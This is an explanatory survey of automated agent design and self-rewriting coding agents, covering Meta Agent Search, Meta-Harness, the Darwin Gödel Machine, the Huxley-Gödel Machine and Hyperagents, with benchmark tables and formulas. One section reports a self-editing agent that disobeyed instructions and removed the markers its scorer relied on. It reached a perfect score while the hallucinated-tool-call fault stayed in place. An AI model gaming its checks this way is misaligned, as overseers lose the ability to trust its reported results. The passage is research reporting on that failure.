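People still do most of that work. Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, both mathematicians outside Google, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made its 2025 discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing early results.

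## Meta Agent Search and Meta-Harness: a model that designs agents

A search can also look for whole agents instead of solutions to single problems. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named this kind of search in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and proposed an algorithm for it, Meta Agent Search. Its proposer is a language model, called the meta agent, which writes the code of agents that run on another model.

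### Agents written as code

Hu and colleagues divide any automated design of agents into three parts:

- The search space is the set of agents that the method can express. Promptbreeder changes only text, so it could never discover that a task needs a second model call to check the first one's answer.
- The search algorithm decides which agent to try next. It has to balance refining designs that work against trying unfamiliar ones.
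- The evaluation function scores an agent. Accuracy on a development set is the usual choice, but the score could also include cost, speed or safety.

The main proposal in Meta Agent Search is its search space, in which each agent is a Python function called `forward` that receives a task and returns an answer. The function can call the model any number of times, use any prompts, run tools, loop or take a vote. Because Python is Turing complete (it can express any computation), the space in principle contains every possible agent, though each run in these experiments tried only 25 or 30.

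Code is a practical way to represent agents because language models already write it well. The programs they propose are much better than random changes would be, and they might do worse in a special notation for agent designs. People can also read the resulting code. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines so that the proposer doesn't have to write everything from scratch. It contains basic functions, such as one that formats a prompt and sends it to the model.

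### Meta Agent Search step by step

1. **Fill the archive.** The search starts with five to seven agents that people designed. One asks for reasoning before the answer, another samples several answers and takes a vote, and a third criticizes and revises its own work.
2. **Ask for a new agent.** The proposer receives the framework, a description of the task, examples of common coding mistakes, and every agent in the archive with its score. The request is for "interestingly new agents", and it encourages the proposer to borrow ideas from research papers. The reply contains the reasoning, a name and the code.
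3. **Check the proposal twice.** The proposer first compares its design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough and fixes any errors. It then checks the code again against the list of common mistakes.
4. **Score the agent.** The program runs it on the development set. If the code crashes, the proposer sees the error message and can try to repair it up to five times.
5. **Store it.** The agent enters the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

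AlphaEvolve's database selects which programs the model sees, whereas Meta Agent Search shows the proposer every earlier design, including the failures, and lets it decide what to build on. Hu and colleagues argue that weak designs can be useful later, and illustrate this with a run on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. In round 3 the proposer wrote an agent that drafts several solutions, refines them and combines the best. It introduced varied feedback in round 5, expert reviewers in round 11 and simulated human comments in round 12. The best agent of the run used all of these ideas.

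The proposer named this agent "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". For each puzzle, it does the following:

1. It asks the model for five programs that transform the grid, and keeps those that solve at least one of the puzzle's examples.
2. It asks for "human-like" feedback on each remaining program, and for reviews by an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a simplicity expert. All of them are the same model with different instructions.
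3. It has the model rewrite each program three times using this feedback, and tests every rewrite on the examples.
4. It gives the three programs that solve the most examples to the model, which writes a final one.

The agent makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, while asking for step-by-step reasoning takes one, so part of the agent's advantage may come from extra computation.

The published code also appears to contain a mistake. To avoid repetition in the reviewers' feedback, the agent splits it into words, puts them into a Python set and joins them again. A set drops duplicates but doesn't preserve order, so the model could receive "the loop is slow and the code is long" as "slow code and long is the loop". This agent still came top, which suggests that drafting and testing several programs mattered more than the elaborate feedback.

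### Results from 2024

GPT-4o, which the paper calls GPT-4, designed the agents, and GPT-3.5 ran them. Both models are now long out of date. Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four tests and scored the resulting agents on held-out questions. DROP has questions about a passage, MGSM has grade-school maths problems in several languages, MMLU covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. DROP scores measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and the other scores are percent accuracy.

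| Test | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO (prompts only) | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search without starting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The agents found by the search clearly beat the hand-designed ones on DROP and MGSM. On MMLU and GPQA, their lead is about as large as the margin of error, roughly ±3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of the harder questions, and that good agent design can catch mistakes in reading and arithmetic but can't supply missing knowledge.

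On MGSM, starting with an empty archive gave a score 14 points higher than starting with the hand-designed agents. Hu and colleagues think the empty archive encouraged wider exploration. But the search also beat the best hand-designed agent on that test by 14 points, so scores may vary widely between runs.

The agents from the MGSM search also worked on other tasks. The best of three reached 69.5 percent on GSM8K, against 43.6 for the best hand-designed agent, and 71.9 on DROP, against 65.8. On GPQA, none of the three beat the best hand-designed agent. The GSM8K baselines were weak. Step-by-step reasoning scored only 34.9 percent, while in 2023 Khattab and colleagues had reported 72.9 percent for GPT-3.5 with worked examples. The two papers used different prompts and probably different versions of GPT-3.5, but a few good examples may have raised the score as much as the new agent design did.

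Results on ARC were more mixed. The best agent from the search solved 13.7 percent of the test puzzles with GPT-3.5, compared with 8.0 percent for the best hand-designed agent. This comparison favours the search, because Hu and colleagues picked the top three agents by their scores on the same 60 test puzzles. They then ran these three on other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the three scored 48.3, 39.7 and 38.7 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for the best hand-designed agent.

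### Whether the archive helps

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the assumption that the proposer learns from earlier designs. They kept the same pair of models and four tests and varied only which designs they showed the proposer. One version showed it the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search. Another showed it only the seven starting agents, so it could not draw on any design it had already produced. A third showed it the seven highest-scoring agents so far. Each search ran for 30 rounds, and the table shows held-out scores averaged over three searches.

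| Test | Best starting agent | Whole archive | Starting agents only | Best seven so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the whole archive gave a lower average than ignoring earlier designs. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, and there were only three searches, so the result doesn't prove that showing the full archive is harmful. But it shows no sign of the accumulating progress that Hu and colleagues described. El and colleagues conclude that showing only the best designs improves learning. Their results support this on the development questions, where this version came out slightly ahead, but on held-out questions it did no better than ignoring earlier designs.

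El and colleagues also asked whether the agents differ enough to complement each other, with each handling the questions that suit it. They represented each agent by its list of scores on the development questions and computed the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for two agents that succeed on exactly the same questions. For agents i and j that are simply right or wrong on each question, it is

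similarity = (number both get right) / √(number i gets right × number j gets right)

Building on the best seven produced the most similar agents, and building on the whole archive produced the least similar. But this measure of similarity rises with accuracy. Two agents that make unrelated mistakes have an expected similarity of about 0.9 if each is 90 percent accurate, and about 0.4 if each is 40 percent accurate. The agents built on the whole archive were also the weakest, which may explain part of their apparent variety. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report similar trends with another measure.

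They also measured the share of questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three searches answered correctly. It averaged 95.9 percent when the proposer ignored earlier designs, 94.4 percent when it used the best seven and 94.2 percent when it used the whole archive. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA, this is weak evidence that the agents have complementary skills, because at least one of 90 agents guessing at random would almost certainly answer any given question correctly.

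### When a designed agent pays for itself

A run of Meta Agent Search cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the other tests, mostly for running the candidate agents. The agents it produces tend to make more model calls than the starting agents, so they also cost more to use.

El and colleagues compare costs per correct answer. Let C₀ be the cost of the search, c the new agent's cost per question and a its accuracy, with c_s and a_s for the best starting agent. After n questions, the new agent is cheaper per correct answer if

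(C₀ + n·c) / (n·a) < c_s / a_s, which gives n > C₀ / (c_s·a/a_s − c)

Suppose a search costs $50 and raises accuracy from 60 to 72 percent, and the old and new agents both cost 1 cent per question. At the old agent's cost per correct answer, 72 percent accuracy would cost 1.2 cents per question. The new agent therefore saves 0.2 cents per question, and the search pays for itself after 50 / (0.012 − 0.010) = 25,000 questions. If the new agent costs 1.2 cents or more per question, the search never pays for itself.

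In the experiments, the search paid for itself only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions, and only in the version that ignored earlier designs. This way of counting suits tasks where a wrong answer is easy to spot and costs nothing beyond the attempt. Where mistakes are expensive, a more accurate agent could be worth the cost of the search after far fewer questions.

### Meta-Harness: giving the proposer the full record

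The proposer in Meta Agent Search receives each agent's code and score but no record of what happened when the agent ran. Hu and colleagues suggested that later systems should analyze the detailed logs. Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues introduced in March 2026, does this with a coding agent as the proposer.

Every candidate gets a folder with its source code, its scores and its traces, which record the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and changes to memory during each rollout. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of this material, far more than a model can read at once. The proposer, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, therefore searches the folders with ordinary commands, opens the files it needs and writes one or more new harnesses. A quick test rejects broken code, and a separate program scores the rest on the development set and saves the new records. A typical run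 tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

Meta-Harness lets the proposer edit any earlier harness, combine several or start afresh, with no rule for choosing a parent. In a ten-round search on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench-2, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, of which 41 percent were source code and 40 percent were traces. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only when coding agents improved around the start of 2026.

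The log of that search shows how the proposer used the record. Its first two harnesses each combined a repair to the control code with a new prompt, and they lowered the score by 5.6 and 6.7 points. In the third round, the proposer noted that both used the same prompt, whose cleanup instructions were making the agent delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the repairs, which reduced the loss to 1.1 points. After three more failures, it left the existing code alone and added one step at the start, which runs a shell command to list the available files, programming languages and memory, and puts the list into the first prompt. This candidate, the best of the run, adds about 80 lines to an existing open harness, Terminus-KIRA, and saves the agent two to four turns of exploring its environment.

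Lee and colleagues tested how much the traces contribute by restricting what the proposer could read in a text classification search. The table shows percent accuracy on the development set for this experiment and for other methods that used the same proposer model and number of evaluations. Best-of-N writes every harness independently from the same starting point.

| Method | Median candidate | Best candidate |
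|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness with code, scores and traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Best-of-N | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |

Without the traces, the proposer did no better than Best-of-N, which generates each candidate without using earlier ones. El and colleagues had similarly found, with a much older model, that a history of code and scores was of little use. Summaries didn't help either, perhaps because they left out the details that explain a failure. The methods had the same number of evaluations but not the same amount of computation, since a proposer that searches through traces reads far more text per round. The scores are also from development examples rather than held-out ones.

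### Results on new and reused tasks

Lee and colleagues tested the finished harnesses in three areas. The last column of the table shows whether the search had already used the test tasks.

| Test | Meta-Harness (%) | Rivals (%) | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 48.6 | ACE 40.9, MCE 40.0 | New examples from the datasets used in the search |
| Text classification, nine more datasets | 73.1 | ACE 70.2 | New datasets |
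| Olympiad maths, average of five models | 38.8 | Dense retrieval 38.1, keyword retrieval 37.5, no retrieval 34.1 | New problems |
| TerminalBench-2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4 | ForgeCode 81.8, Capy 75.3, Terminus-KIRA 74.7 | Same 89 tasks as the search |
| TerminalBench-2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.6 | Goose 35.5, Terminus-KIRA 33.7 | Same 89 tasks as the search |

In the text classification tests, a model with fixed weights sees labelled examples one at a time, and the harness controls what is stored and what the model sees for each new case. ACE and MCE are earlier harnesses. The winning Meta-Harness design builds a prompt that lists all the possible labels, gives the most relevant past example for each, and then shows pairs of very similar examples with different labels, so that the model can see where one category ends and another begins. This design uses 11,400 tokens of context, compared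 with 50,800 for ACE.

Most of Meta-Harness's 7.7-point lead over ACE comes from one dataset, where the task is to predict criminal charges from case descriptions. Meta-Harness's accuracy on it was 45 percent and ACE's was 29. On predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, Meta-Harness scored 14 percent and ACE 16. The smaller lead on nine new datasets is better evidence that the design is useful in general.

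In the maths tests, the harness retrieves a few examples from a collection of about 535,000 solved problems and adds them to the prompt. The search produced a program that sorts problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and picks examples differently for each, using only keyword matching. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points over no retrieval "across five held-out models", but they used one of the five, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness. The other four gained about 5 points on average, so the harness did transfer to models that played no part in the search. However, dense retrieval, a standard method that compares numerical representations of the problems' meaning, also raised those four by about 5 points when it supplied five examples.

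The evidence from TerminalBench-2 is weaker because the search and the evaluation used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues say that these are too few to divide and that other teams also tune their harnesses on the benchmark. They checked the evolved code for task-specific text, and the list of available tools is clearly not an answer to any particular task. But with Opus 4.6, the harness beat Terminus-KIRA, its starting point, by only 1.7 points, or one or two tasks. Choosing the best of several candidates on the same tasks could produce that lead by chance. With Haiku 4.5, the lead was 3.9 points, or three to four tasks. ForgeCode scored higher with Opus, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its score from the public code. Later studies have tested harness search with equal budgets and separate test tasks.

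### Better harnesses for small models

Automatic design has a stronger economic case when it lets a small model replace a large one. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven kinds of routine work, such as checking attendance records, approving budgets and writing website tests. For each task, they used 20 percent of the examples to find failures and 20 percent to choose between harnesses, and held out the remaining 60 percent for testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the harnesses for three small models. The table compares the small models' average accuracy on the held-out examples with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro in the standard harness.

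| Model | Standard harness (%) | Optimized harness (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4 | 80.2 | $0.071 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9 | 74.8 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5 | 25.0 | $0.099 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7 | Not tested | $1.735 |

Optimization significantly improved results for 16 of the 21 model-task pairs, and in seven of them the small model caught up with the large one. Gemma reached 89 percent of the large model's accuracy at 4 percent of the cost. The comparison would be less favourable to the small models if the large model also had an optimized harness.

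On budget approval, Gemma rose from 75.0 to 98.3 percent, slightly above Gemini's 97.3. The new harness gives Gemma a fixed plan and fewer tools. It also blocks the model from sending the same message to the same person twice, which stops it from getting stuck in a loop. According to Yang and colleagues, such gains occur because much of the difficulty is the same in every instance of a task, so the proposer can solve it once and write the solution into the harness.

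This explanation fits the results on varied tasks. When Yang and colleagues mixed more kinds of workflow into two of the tasks, accuracy with optimized harnesses fell from 89.1 to 68.0 percent. The harness also can't make up for every ability a model lacks. Ministral, the weakest model, scored zero on monitoring stock levels and on detecting anomalies in sensor data, before and after optimization.

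Each search had a budget of $20, which Yang and colleagues say a company would recover after 13 uses on average. But they ran three searches for each pair and kept the best harness, so the full cost was up to $60 and the break-even point was closer to 40 uses. This is still far below the 15,000 questions that El and colleagues found, mainly because Yang and colleagues replaced a model that costs more than 20 times as much per task. El and colleagues compared a new agent with cheap agents on the same small model, so it could save little on each question. Yang and colleagues' calculation ignores the loss of accuracy, but Gemma would still be much cheaper per correct result.

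The study informally supports two of the findings on Meta-Harness. The proposer worked better with raw traces than with a tidied version, which sometimes omitted useful details. The proposer's quality also mattered. A cheaper model allowed more rounds, but its diagnoses and final harnesses were worse. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, similarly found that successful runs called the scorer sparingly and spent longer on each design, while weak runs settled early on a minimal design.

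Transfer between models is less certain. Yang and colleagues found that each small model fails in its own way: Qwen sometimes writes tool calls in the wrong format, for example, while Ministral has trouble using the file editor. The researchers recommend running a new search whenever the model changes. The maths harness from Meta-Harness may have transferred better because it only selects examples for the model to read, which depends less on how a particular model behaves.

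In Meta Agent Search, Meta-Harness and the work on small models, people wrote the proposer's own harness, and it stays the same during the search. *Self-Harness* (2026) removes the separate proposer by having one model with fixed weights both work on the tasks and suggest edits to the harness it runs in.

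## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers described programs that rewrite themselves long before language models could write code. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* gave a strict mathematical description of a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so later systems test their changes instead.

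### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine works on a task while another part of the program, the proof searcher, goes through possible proofs about the machine itself. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its goal, expressed as a utility to maximize. Before making a change, it needs a proof that

E[utility if it switches to the new code now] > E[utility if it keeps its code and goes on searching]

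As soon as it finds one, it replaces its code. The new code can differ in any part, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side already counts any better changes that the searcher might find later, so the proof shows that waiting would not be better, which is why Schmidhuber calls the changes globally optimal. But Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine may miss changes that would help.

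A more practical obstacle is that nobody can write such proofs for a realistic system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to show how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool on every future task.

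The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with an improver, a program that uses a language model to write better versions of other programs. The improver then rewrites its own code to raise its meta-utility, a score based on the quality of the solutions it produces. The language model stays fixed, so only the code that calls it can improve. Zhang and colleagues object that the skills that raise the meta-utility are not always the ones self-improvement requires.

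### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by working on coding. Each candidate is a coding agent, a folder of Python code around a fixed model. The agent can read, write and run code, so rewriting itself is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect an agent that improves at coding to also improve at rewriting itself. Meta Agent Search, in contrast, uses the same proposer throughout.

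The starting agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The search then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program draws an agent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
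3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test in stages.** The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, a child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
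5. **Store the child.** It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on an agent's score α, which is the share of tasks it solved, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code. Each agent with a score below 100 percent gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of being the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scorers. The second favours agents that have had few children, so the search doesn't keep returning to the same one.

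Suppose the archive contains two agents. A has a score of 0.5 and four children, while B has a score of 0.4 and none.

| Agent | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.100 | 27% |
| B | 0.269 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.269 | 73% |

The program is nearly three times as likely to choose B, although A scores higher. If neither had any children, it would choose A 65 percent of the time. Once B had two successful children, its weight would fall to 0.090, just below A's, though the new children would also be candidates by then. An agent with a score of 0.2, like the starting agent on SWE-bench, has a score factor of 0.047, so its chance of being chosen is small but never zero.

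### Results on coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked to make sure they were solvable, and Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while the much cheaper o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

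The best agent on SWE-bench solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The smaller gain there suggests that the search overfitted somewhat to its development tasks. The SWE-bench result was measured on the same tasks used to select agents, so it has no comparable check for overfitting.

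Many of the changes are ones a programmer might make. One agent replaced its tool for overwriting whole files with one that swaps a single passage of text, and many later agents descend from that agent. Other changes let agents view a file by line numbers, or make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

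The researchers tested the parts of the system by changing one at a time. The last column shows how many of the agents produced in the SWE-bench runs could still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) | Still able to edit code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | Not reported |
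| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |

Removing the archive did the most damage, because one bad edit then affects every later agent. Always choosing the highest scorer resembles the approach of SICA, another self-improving coding agent from 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA uses the best agent so far as the editor for the next round.

The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most direct test of self-improvement. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so letting the editor improve accounts for about 11 of the complete system's 30-point gain. On Polyglot, letting the editor improve accounts for 10 of 24 points, but with 50 tasks, 10 points is five tasks. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the complete system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3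 points.

A full run on SWE-bench also cost more, at about $22,000 over about two weeks, compared with $10,000 for either the version with a fixed editor or the one without an archive. Much of the difference probably comes from testing more working agents. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so the total would be about $14,000 if 51.3 percent of 80 agents passed the first stage, and about $9,000 if 32.5 percent did. The complete system therefore had more working candidates to choose from, partly because its editors broke fewer of them. With equal money, the simpler versions could have run about twice as long, although the one with a fixed editor had already stopped making much progress.

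The final agents also worked with other models, but the benefit varied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0, compared with 23.0. The Polyglot agent gained only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its improvements may have mainly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini.

Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent from the Polyglot search. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent.

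### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result. For example, it could report that all tests had passed without running any. The researchers gave each agent a score of up to 2 for how well it prevented this. The scorer relied partly on markers that the agent's own code produced when it used a tool.

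Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached 2.0 after two edits, but it had disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers. This left the fault in place and stopped the scorer from detecting the imaginary calls. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. They had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-editing, and found that such cases were more common when the code wasn't hidden.

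Any search can reward a candidate for exploiting a flaw in its scorer. Self-modification adds another risk, because the agent may be able to rewrite the code that records its behaviour. A scorer is safer if its evidence comes from outside the code the agent can rewrite. The archive at least preserves every edit, so people can see how an agent got its score.

The main experiments also had a possible leak. The model that diagnosed failures had access to the hidden tests, so its requests could have included answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the agents' changes and found no sign of this. The gains on the other benchmark also suggest that the agents had not simply memorized answers.

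### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score as a sign that an agent will produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score often doesn't match the quality of its descendants. On two benchmarks, the measures that the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA use to choose parents had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with agents' long-term potential for improvement.

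Wang and colleagues define an agent's potential by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. If C(a) is the clade of agent a at the end of the search and U(b) is the true performance of agent b, then a's clade metaproductivity is

CMP(a) = E[ max of U(b) over all b in C(a) ]

This is the expected performance of the best agent in the clade. It depends on edits that haven't happened yet, so the search estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

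estimate = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

In an invented example, two agents have each produced two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 6 and 5 of 20 | 21/60 = 35% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 11 and 12 of 20 | 31/60 = 52% |

With these scores, the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would favour A over B by 65 to 35 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, whose children have done better. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around that agent's clade estimate and edits the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few test results has a wide distribution, so it still has a chance of being chosen. As the search continues, the distributions narrow and the choice becomes less random.

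The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, so a poor agent can use up many tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after each test whether to run another or create a new agent. It creates one when N^α is at least the number of agents so far, where N is the number of tests run and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, for example, 100 tests allow about 10 agents and 400 tests allow about 20.

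At the end, the search returns an agent that is very likely to be good, rather than the one with the highest average. For each agent, it computes the performance level that the agent has, say, a 95 percent chance of exceeding, and it picks the agent with the highest level. An agent that passed 3 of 3 tasks gets a level of about 47 percent, while one that passed 80 of 100 gets about 73 percent, so the search picks the second agent.

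Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, assuming that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every edit uses the same amount. The proof doesn't apply directly to their system, which estimates CMP from the average of past results, because that average can be far from the expected best of future ones. Still, the estimate correlated much more strongly with long-term potential, at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks. Part of this advantage may come from the estimate already including some descendants' results.

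On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found an agent that scored 56.7 percent, while the two older systems reached 53.3 and 50.0 percent. It also used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The scores would fit a test of 60 tasks. The leads would then be only two and four tasks, so the saving in computation is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45 percent of its budget.

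The researchers base their claim of "human-level" performance on another test. They ran a search with GPT-5 mini, then gave the resulting agent the stronger GPT-5. On SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of tasks, the agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

Other methods keep the growing tree of agents but change what guides the search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) ranks candidates by comparing them in pairs instead of scoring each one. The paper also describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent and uses the reviewer's judgments before running the full tests.

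All these searches depend on the editor making useful changes, which is harder outside coding. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applied the Huxley-Gödel Machine to planning trips and choosing items for a shopping cart. After 4,000 trial plans, the share of fully correct trips had risen only from 25.0 to 30.4 percent, and the share of correct carts was still 50.8 percent. In the shopping search, 41.8 percent of edits repeated a type of change the search had already tried.

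Paul and colleagues then gave the editor a summary of the results of earlier edits in the same lineage. They also had it write some children to correct the parent's most common errors. With the same number of trial plans, accuracy reached 64.4 percent on trips and 66.7 percent on carts. Some of the earlier difficulty therefore came from the information the editor received.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

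An agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at programming, so a search for good poetry agents might never improve their ability to edit their own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang also led, a fixed procedure that people wrote for coding determines what each agent should improve. In the new system, agents can rewrite that procedure too.

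A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the scorer grades, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. At the start, the task agent makes one model call and returns the reply. The meta agent gets the locations of the code and past results, the number of rounds left, and instructions to change anything it chooses. The archive and the choice of parents work much as before.

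On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although their starting program was not designed for coding. Over five runs, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. The researchers then ran a joint search on two other kinds of work:

- **Paper review:** predicting whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper.
- **Robot rewards:** writing a reward function, which tells a simulated four-legged robot what counts as success. The scorer trains the robot's controller by reinforcement learning and measures how it moves. The search used walking forward, while the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible.

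The table gives the median test scores of five runs, after 100 rounds each. A score of 1.0 in paper review would mean that every prediction was correct.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding version | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
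| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents scored significantly higher than every version except the one adapted to the new tasks by hand. Their main achievement is therefore matching that version without the manual work. On the robot test, hyperagents usually found rewards that make the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often found only rewards that make it stand tall. The statistics are based on only five runs. With five pairs, an exact two-sided version of the test used can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the reported values below 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or an approximation.

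The rise from zero in paper review also overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format. If accepted and rejected papers were equally common, an agent that guessed in the right format would score about 0.5. The scoring rules also magnified early failures, because an agent that failed the first stage in either kind of work got zero for the remaining tasks in both.

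### Whether the skill of improving carries over

The researchers wanted to know whether a meta agent learns something general about improving agents. They took hyperagents from the searches on papers and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve a task agent but could not change itself. The measure, imp@50, is the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best new one:

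imp@50 = score of the best task agent after 50 rounds − score of the starting task agent

| Parts from the earlier search | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the meta agent, so the earlier search did produce a better improver. Two tools that meta agents added during the search may partly explain this: a program that records scores over time and a memory for notes on what had worked. In one note, a meta agent wrote that an agent from round 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, while one from round 64 was more balanced, and suggested combining their strengths. According to a later note, the next revision went too far and accepted 94 percent of papers.

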